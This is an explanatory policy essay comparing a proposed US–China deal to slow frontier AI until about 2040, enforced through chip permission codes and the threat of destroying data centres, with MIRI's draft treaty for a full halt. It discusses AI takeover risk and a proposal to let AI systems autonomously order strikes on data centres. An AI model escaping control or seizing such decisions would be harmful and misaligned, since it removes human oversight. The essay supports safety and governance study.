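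Enforcing the deal would not even improve China's chances in the race, since its share of the world's compute would fall from 20% to 8%. To go ahead, China would have to believe that a fast intelligence explosion was so likely to end in an AI takeover that both countries were better off without their data centres. Even if the leaders who signed the deal believed this, their successors might not. Companies would also lobby hard against enforcement. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and a decision to destroy most of the physical economy would face far more pressure.

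A rough calculation shows how the problem would grow. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival's breach will cost it everything, and that destroying the compute would prevent this at a cost of a fraction *c* of everything it values. It should destroy the compute if

*p* > *c*

If AI is a small part of the economy and *c* is 2%, a 2% risk of disaster justifies acting, but if *c* has risen to 50%, the government has to think disaster more likely than not to justify it. A government that cared mainly about its citizens' lives would put *c* much lower than one that cared mainly about output. But Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be significant at first and keep rising as the economy came to depend on AI. The threat would therefore be most believable in the early 2030s and least believable in the late 2030s, when there would be the most extra compute to worry about.

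Kokotajlo wants destruction to have a high cost, because countries might otherwise use it whenever they were angry about a tariff. He expects them to accept the cost if a rival does something terrifying enough, and to rely on ordinary diplomacy otherwise. He also described to 80,000 Hours how the threat might fail. In his scenario, a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI takes office after several good years. Researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and are "too chicken" to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead.

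He considers even this much better than the world's current path, because people would have had years to write and criticise safety cases. That reply is fair if other governments hold back because the evidence for safety is good, but much weaker if they hold back because they are divided, badly informed or slow. The race would then run on all the compute built since the signing, and the world could be worse off than with no deal. Kokotajlo takes this possibility seriously. He called it reasonable to prefer a plan that bans new data centres, and said he would be very happy with one.

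Davidson suggests another way to make the threat believable. As the stock of compute grew, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without asking a human. A rival could then no longer count on a president hesitating. But a false alarm could destroy most of the world's economy before anyone looked at the evidence. Governments would also have to give an AI this decision several years before the alignment research was due to show whether AI could be trusted with it.

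### Destroying compute for other reasons

Some critics worry that governments would be too willing to destroy compute. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres could make a crisis less stable. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, so a country that thinks it may be under attack can wait before responding. Data centres beside a rival's border could not survive an attack, so an owner that expected to lose them might act first. Friedman lists seizure, sabotage and destruction during a false alarm among the dangers.

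A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, writing on LessWrong, adds that a government might destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the American economy came to depend on chips more than China's did, China could come out ahead by destroying everyone's compute. China, in turn, might fear that an unstable American president would do the same on impulse. By accepting the plan, a leader of either country would exchange a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival.

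Critics can be right both that governments would be too timid to use their power to destroy the data centres and that they might use it recklessly, because the two criticisms apply to different governments in different situations. A cautious government with a lot to lose might tolerate a breach, while a desperate one might destroy the data centres during a war over Taiwan. Kokotajlo partly accepts this, saying he wants destruction to offer a way out of a world war instead of a way into one. That would help if the two countries were already about to fight, because each could do enormous damage to the other without killing many people, but it would not help much if the loss of the data centres started the fighting.

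### The countries in between

Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography rather than as sovereign countries with their own interests. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz replies that he doesn't see this as an especially hard part of the problem, provided the economics work out.

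Kokotajlo says governments could choose other hosts if Canada or Mongolia refused. He thinks many countries would want the role because it would give them power. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and could otherwise be left out of the AI transformation. In return for the land, it might get a share in some of the data centres and the right to see what happens inside them. It could also destroy them, since they would be on its territory.

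He is probably right that some country would agree, but its new power could cause problems later. A host could threaten to shut down the data centres to get more money, or its larger neighbour could pressure it to shut them down. A future Canadian government might want China's data centres gone for its own reasons, and Beijing would find it hard to believe that Washington wasn't involved. The agreement would need rules about what hosts may do, and a way to tell a host's own decision from an attack by the rival next door.

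### What China would gain from a failed deal

China is behind the United States in compute and algorithms. As Davidson reads Plan A, China would nearly catch up in compute. It would also catch up in algorithms, because everyone would publish them. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new compute, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. If the governments destroyed it, China would go back to having a tenth as much compute as the United States, but it would keep the latest algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, and it has more industrial capacity to rebuild with. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably leave the whole world under a single dictator.

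He does not think this is decisive, because Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. He would still prefer a version that kept more of America's lead.

Kokotajlo denies that China beats the United States in Plan A. He correctly points out that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout, but that lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. His stronger argument is that China already gets many of its ideas from American companies, some from public sources and others through leaks. He assumes that Chinese intelligence services have thoroughly penetrated all the American AI companies. If so, the United States would give up less by publishing its algorithms than it seems. It would still give up a large advantage in hardware, which would matter most if the deal failed and governments left the new data centres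 standing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mowshowitz calls Plan A's mechanism a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which its supporters proposed in 2025 as a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. If any state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. Supporters say the leading powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to prepare for it and to make clear in advance how they would escalate. The two ideas differ mainly in timing and consent. Under the earlier idea, rivals would stop one country's project before it succeeded, without that country's agreement and possibly on its own soil, whereas under Plan A, both countries' new data centres would be destroyed after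 a deal had failed, in places the two had chosen for the purpose. Governments could use the earlier idea now, and they might fall back on it if Plan A collapsed. However, each would have to guess how much progress its rival would tolerate, and an attack on a data centre on a rival's soil could easily start a war.

### Smaller breaches and smaller responses

Most breaches would not justify wrecking the world economy. Kokotajlo says that in a dispute like the one over continual learning, the United States might complain, impose tariffs or extra controls, or leave China out of the next Olympics. Friedman would add crisis hotlines, outside bodies to settle disputes, and a waiting period before a country could withdraw.

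None of these would stop an intelligence explosion that took a few weeks. The permission codes might, if engineers designed the chips to start again when the codes resumed. A government that saw something alarming could then withhold the codes for a single data centre for a few days while inspectors investigated. The rival would probably do the same in return, but both could switch the chips back on afterwards. A president would find this far easier than destroying half the economy, so a rival would be more likely to believe the threat. A false alarm would also do much less damage. Governments would have to limit how often they could withhold codes, or they would do it in every trade dispute.

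Destroying compute would be a poor response to a covert project, because it would help the cheating government by eliminating the legal data centres and missing the hidden one. If the world's stock fell from 30 billion H100-equivalents to reserves of 300 million, a covert project with 1.5 million would go from 0.005% of the total to about 0.5%. The threat of destruction might still discourage a government from starting such a project.

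| What happens | What other governments could do first | What they could do if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a disputed method in a declared data centre | Object publicly and open talks between regulators | Impose tariffs or export controls, or withhold codes for that site |
| Inspectors can no longer tell what some declared chips are doing | Ask the operator to switch them off | Withhold codes for that site |
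| Evidence points to a covert project | Demand an inspection and the surrender of the chips | Raise the capability ceiling to stay ahead, sabotage the project or, at the extreme, attack it |
| A government announces that it will leave the deal | Hold it to the waiting period, with inspectors still in place | Withhold codes for all its new chips |
| A government openly starts an intelligence explosion | Withhold all codes at once | Destroy the new data centres and fall back on reserves |

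Attacking a covert project would be very dangerous, since the site would probably be on the cheating country's own territory and not in Canada or Mongolia. Other governments would at least have time to demand access first, because the project would be years away from superintelligence if the team's estimates are right.

A country that gave six months' notice of withdrawal in 2038 could finish an intelligence explosion long before the notice ran out if its chips could run whatever it liked. The waiting period would protect others only if the chips still needed their codes until the last day, and if the country then left without the compute it had built under the deal.

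## Getting Washington and Beijing to sign

Rules for leaving the deal matter only if governments join it, and Plan A's authors do not expect them to. They put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates run from 3% to 15%, and that their analysis puts the risk of a serious breakdown within ten years at 48%. On the wider range, the chance that governments sign the deal and also keep it working for a decade is between

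0.05 × 0.52 ≈ 3% and 0.20 × 0.52 ≈ 10%

These are guesses about politics by people who mostly forecast technology.

### Who has to sign

The plan calls for a deal among all the major powers, as Axios reported, but the United States and China would sign first. Those two countries own nearly 90% of the world's AI compute, according to the plan's figures. The countries that control parts of the chip supply chain would sign next, followed by everyone else.

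Alexander thinks the later signatures would be easy to get. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that the important chip companies are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". He thinks other countries could do little with AI on their own, and he calls sharing the benefits with them a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. Friedman expects these countries to bargain hard over technology, exemptions, security guarantees and money.

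Friedman is more convincing about the supply chain. Inspectors have to count chips at the factories, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't give Chinese inspectors the right to enter factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

| Government | What its companies supply | What it might want in return |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips (TSMC) | Security guarantees |
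| Netherlands | The machines that print the finest circuits (ASML) | Freedom to sell more of them to China |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Fewer restrictions on its companies' factories in China |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Access to frontier AI and a share of new data centres |

These countries would have a commercial reason to join Plan A in particular. It lets the world's compute grow about ten-thousandfold, so their companies would sell far more than under a cap on chips. Washington has also persuaded two of them, the Netherlands and Japan, to cooperate before. They agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, a few months after Washington did. But Plan A would require them to let Chinese inspectors in, which is a different request from keeping technology from China.

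Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing claims the island and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. Taiwan has got round this problem before, by joining the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" in January 2002, a few weeks after China joined. The greater difficulty is that China might ask for concessions on Taiwan in return for an AI deal. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wants Trump to rule this out and to base decisions such as arms sales on Taiwan's security needs and American law.

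### Why China might accept

The simplest reason for China to sign is that it is losing the AI race. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit a country that expects to come second. He adds that Chinese leaders have much the same worries as American ones: AI is moving too fast, it is disrupting society, and nobody can rule out an existential risk.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) gives an idea of how far behind China is. It compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American site's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy.

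The compute gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Dean estimates that the US has five or six times as much compute as China now and will have about ten times as much by 2029. By Kokotajlo's square-root rule, if American companies needed a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, Chinese companies with a tenth of the compute would need about three years, minus any time they saved by copying.

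Chinese officials and scholars have also asked for cooperation on AI safety. At the White House in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. These statements are easy for Beijing to make because none of them commits it to admitting inspectors.

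### Why China might refuse

Being behind gives Chinese leaders a reason to sign only if they think the first country to reach some level of AI will gain a lasting advantage. If they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, a lag of months or even a few years may not look disastrous. China accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and its leaders might expect it to gain more from putting slightly older AI into its factories than the United States gains from having the best model.

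Friedman says the plan's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has not yet grasped how important superintelligence is, and will change its mind once it does. He objects that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their control to stronger AI under an agreement that exposes their research, limits their armed forces and weakens the Party.

China's chip purchases provide some evidence for this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy under licence, while they tried to build their own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that China was probably many years behind. A government that wanted above all to catch up would presumably buy every H200 it could get. China's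 restraint suggests that it highly values self-reliance, which Plan A would reduce.

Chinese suspicion of American motives is another obstacle. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recounts meeting Communist Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories in Beijing. He told one of them that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. When Americans began arguing publicly about slowing AI, Chinese experts said both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

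Even Chinese experts who favour cooperation want something much smaller than Plan A. One such expert, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic". She recommends narrow steps, such as exchanges on AI safety testing, simulated AI emergencies, and ways to communicate about incidents. She also warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

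### American objections

The terms that make Plan A attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are hard to sell in Washington. Friedman points out that if the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as a way to contain it, enforced by inspectors. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using.

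Many Americans also doubt that China would keep its word. A former State Department arms control expert writes in CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or abide by them. Verification is supposed to deal with the risk that Beijing breaks its commitments, but it does nothing about Beijing's reluctance to make them.

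The president would need help from people he doesn't control. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' constitutional claims, and individual states influence where anyone can build. Friedman complains that the scenario gives the American government China's power to command industry and makes the Chinese government as open to auditors as America's.

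A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. New START passed 71 to 26 in 2010, with six more votes than it needed. A president could avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but Trump abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018 without needing anyone's permission. Congress could instead approve the deal as an ordinary law, which a later president could not simply ignore. That would probably be the best compromise, although sixty senators would usually have to agree to hold the vote.

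### Whether any terms would suit both

Friedman argues that verification cannot create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. A simple model shows when he would be right. Suppose the winner of a race gets everything, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Under a deal, the two countries divide the benefits, with a lower risk of catastrophe. The smallest share a country should accept is then

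chance of winning × (1 − risk in a race) ÷ (1 − risk under the deal)

If the two minimum shares add up to less than 100%, some division leaves both countries better off.

| What the two governments believe | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race risk 50%, deal risk 15%; both think the US has a 90% chance of winning | 53% | 6% | 59% |
| Race risk 10%, deal risk 5%; both think the US has a 90% chance of winning | 85% | 9% | 95% |
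| Same risks as above, but China thinks it has a 30% chance of winning | 85% | 28% | 114% |

The first row is close to Kokotajlo's view of the risks. Under Plan A, the United States would have about 64% of the two countries' combined compute in 2040. If the benefits were divided in the same proportion as compute, the United States should accept that division in the first row and refuse it in the other two. In the last row, no division would work, however good the inspectors were.

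The model leaves out other countries, the chance that the deal breaks down, and every outcome between total victory and total defeat. But it explains why people disagree about whether a deal is feasible. Those who think a race would probably end in disaster see plenty of room for one, while those who think the risk is modest see almost none. An accident that frightened both governments might therefore improve the chances of a deal more than better terms would.

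### Threatening China into a deal

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States has to offer limits that bind both countries. To get China to accept them, the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or restrictions that would hold China back if it refused. In the model, this threat lowers China's chance of winning a race, so China should be willing to accept a smaller share.

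Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, and Washington already does so, most recently through the November rules on overseas data centres. The United States could offer to relax such rules in exchange for a deal, and Friedman would support conditional relief from export controls. However, restrictions help in bargaining only if China believes that Washington would lift them. They also become less effective as China builds its own chips, and the low demand for H200s suggests that the threat to withhold chips may already be weak.

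China can also retaliate. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student-contest essay on China Focus, the University of California San Diego's China blog, describes how Beijing answered earlier American trade pressure by restricting rare earths, while companies rerouted their supply chains. A threat would also confirm what the Chinese experts quoted by Sputnik already believe about American motives.

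The Plan A team now favours starting with restraint at home. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says the reverse order may be better. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal, so China would slow down too. Kokotajlo would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. If research now uses about half, this rule would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5 and, by the square-root rule, slow research by about 37%.

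Restraint at home and threats abroad could work together, because an American threat would look less like containment if American companies had already accepted the limits Washington was demanding of China. But China might take advantage of an American pause and continue developing AI, which is why Lifland would resume American development if negotiations failed.

### What people in the industry have urged

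In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, according to a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

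In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies who have the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research.

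Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so the United States probably needs an international deal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

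Anthropic has also acted on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A six-week training delay by a single company can therefore gain the world only about a twentieth of that time, presumably because its competitors carry on and its own researchers keep working.

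Waiting periods would do more, but they would still gain far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for or the ten years Plan A is meant to provide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model with different waits. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

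### What the governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than company leaders have urged. The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and more than two years passed without official talks.

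Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At their September summit, they set up the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By November, Bessent said the dialogue existed and the governments were establishing the channel.

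| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Who would take part and what they would discuss |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
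| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How this would work |

The last two rows have serious gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained how severe an incident must be to warrant using the incident channel. We know of the Shenzhen understanding from Bessent's description of it after the meeting on 19 November, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has said how it will work. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules the same week as that meeting.

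The two governments use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements of the September agreement. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese one refers to AI. This is easy to fix, but a treaty to delay superintelligence would need a term that excludes today's chatbots.

None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become, how much compute a company may use or what research it may do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to be a major subject. The existing dialogue is still valuable because it brings together officials who might one day negotiate a slowdown.

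### What governments could prepare now

Some of the work toward a deal would be useful even if no one signed it. The officials could start by defining terms. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to agree on little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Every limit in Plan A depends on these definitions. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the governments also define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. They could publish their agreements as joint guidelines, for example on how to test models for dangerous abilities and when to warn the other country that a model has escaped.

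Verification needs the most preparation. IFP would use the dialogue to prepare for it, and Kokotajlo wants engineers to build and test the devices now, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the initial equipment at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Friedman notes that the scenario has the system working worldwide in about three years, even though its own assessment lists core parts as off track or not started. If Friedman is right, funding prototypes in 2027 may matter more than anything the presidents say in Miami.

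Each country could also start a register of its own chips without waiting for the other. Suppose the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months. In two years it will have grown by a factor of

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

so chips made after today will supply about 91% of the total. A register that recorded only new chips, from the factory to the data centre, would therefore cover most of the world's compute by the end of 2028, and inspectors would have far fewer old sales to trace. Each government would have to decide how much of its register to show the other. It could keep the entries secret at first and hand over only a hash of them.

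## How the terms differ from a full halt

A register of chips would be as useful for stopping AI development as for slowing it. The AI Futures Project calls a full stop Plan S. Its *Plan A*, a list of open questions published a day after the scenario, defines Plan S as an indefinite halt on all progress in frontier AI, meant to last at least a few years. Versions of Plan S differ in what would have to happen before development resumed, such as progress on alignment, working lie detectors, or ways to make people more intelligent.

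*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a full halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025 and has since revised it. It contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that kept everyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model for that ability, the coalition would presume that anyone who broke the training limits was trying to build superintelligence.

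### What would stop and what could continue

The main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exception |

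The ban would cover training runs that use more than about a third of the computation, measured in FLOP, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above that threshold. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

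For a run in the middle range, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. One inspector from each country would have to agree in writing before the run could start. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, counted thirty days without an answer as approval.

Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, and keep it in a declared data centre. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the two thresholds in

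10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62.5 million seconds ≈ 2 years

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the higher compute threshold in under three hours, so inspectors would go to the largest sites first. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster. That deadline looks unrealistic, since the proposal's timetable allows until the second year for the smallest clusters.

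Data centres could keep running existing models under inspection. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require cables too slow for training. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

Letting people use existing models has become riskier since MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, MIRI thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that today's models can already speed up AI research considerably, and a halt signed now would still let people use them. Inspectors would have to check what people used the models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

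### Why the halt includes a ban on research

A limit on FLOP would soon become too loose if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the training limit after *n* years to

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate. It would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and after ten years it would be below the computing power of a smartphone. No government could inspect everything above that.

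MIRI's draft would ban research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, if the work did not advance general capabilities.

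Each government would set up an agency to tell researchers which topics were restricted and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on those topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations. Governments might also pay researchers to work on something else. In 1994, several governments founded the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

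Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This is a good argument about large laboratories, but they admit that an unusual approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Counting researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research.

If the ban cut algorithmic progress to a fifth of its former pace, ten years would bring a ninefold gain (3²) instead of a 59,000-fold gain (3¹⁰). The training limit would then have to fall only to about 10²³ FLOP. But progress might come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

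The coalition's technical body would look for such gains by testing models from the middle range. If this year's 10²³ FLOP models were better than last year's, that would probably mean methods had improved. The body's director could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government that wanted the higher limit back could get it by withholding approval. It would be safer to keep the lower limit until both agreed to raise it.

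### Who would decide and enforce

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposed a council of fifteen countries that would make most decisions by majority vote. The current draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which must agree on everything. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the coalition and might later get seats.

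The council has to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. This should make the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it weakens the inspections. MIRI's draft partly makes up for that by giving both countries all of the technical body's information and leaving them free to use their own spies and satellites, and blocking an inspection would also look suspicious.

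A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was heading for superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb it. The member would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it was measured. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its territory.

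The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

| Term | Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 and use AI to solve alignment first | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
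| Start | About a year before AI takes over coding | As soon as governments agree, before AI can automate AI research |
| Training limit | A capability ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training |
| Chip production | Rapid growth, with inspectors counting the chips | Continues under inspection; the council may cap it |
| Research | Allowed unless governments ban a method | No general capability research or better AI chips; narrow applications allowed |
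| Deployment | New models up to the ceiling, but no new advanced open weights | Existing models, plus small or exempted new ones |
| Secrecy | Companies publish nearly all methods and protect model weights | Nobody may publish prohibited research; inspectors protect trade secrets |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy, tariffs, then destruction of new data centres | Inspections, sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
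| Length | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Exit | Both sides fall back on reserves of chips | Twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters |

### A drug company's request

Suppose a company wants to train a drug-discovery model using 10²⁵ FLOP in the third year of either agreement. The run would take about twelve days on 10,000 H100s.

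Under MIRI's halt, the company could not go ahead without an exemption. The draft encourages research on drug discovery, but it limits training runs by size, and this one is ten times the limit. The coalition may exempt medical technology, provided the technical body's director considers the project safe and neither Washington nor Beijing objects. The company would then train under the technical body's supervision, using approved techniques.

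The decision should depend largely on the kind of model. There would be a good case for approving a model trained only on proteins and chemical compounds, because it would be unlikely to learn to write software or plan. The director should refuse a general language model trained on medical papers along with everything else, because it would probably get better at AI research too. Many useful models might fall between these two. A government could also use its veto to hold back a foreign competitor while claiming to be worried about safety.

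If the director refused, the company could still run an existing model, train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, or ask to train a new one with a tenth of the compute it wanted. Governments would need to count successive runs on the same model together, or the company could reach 10²⁵ FLOP through a hundred permitted runs of 10²³ each. The coalition would hold its first review conference that year, so the company's government could also argue there for a wider medical exemption.

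Under Plan A, the same run would hardly attract attention. If governments had signed in 2029, the world might have about 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032, which could do 10²⁵ operations in two seconds. The company would train the model in a declared data centre, publish its methods and keep the weights secure. Regulators would check that the model was below the capability ceiling and used no banned technique. The company might not need the run at all, because general models at the ceiling might already be good at designing drugs.

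The greatest danger might be someone using the model to design a toxin or pathogen. Neither a FLOP limit nor a ceiling on general capability would detect that, so regulators under both agreements would need separate biological tests. The main difference is that if the authorities did nothing, Plan A would let the company proceed, while MIRI's halt would stop it.

### Why Plan A's authors prefer a slowdown

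Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that the authors sympathise with Plan S but expect it to be unstable and hard to get support for. If an agreement will probably break down eventually, they want to use the time it lasts to develop AI that can help with alignment. They also want the public to see benefits, such as the citizen's dividend, that give people a reason to keep the agreement going. A halt that failed after ten years might leave the world with little more safety research than it started with.

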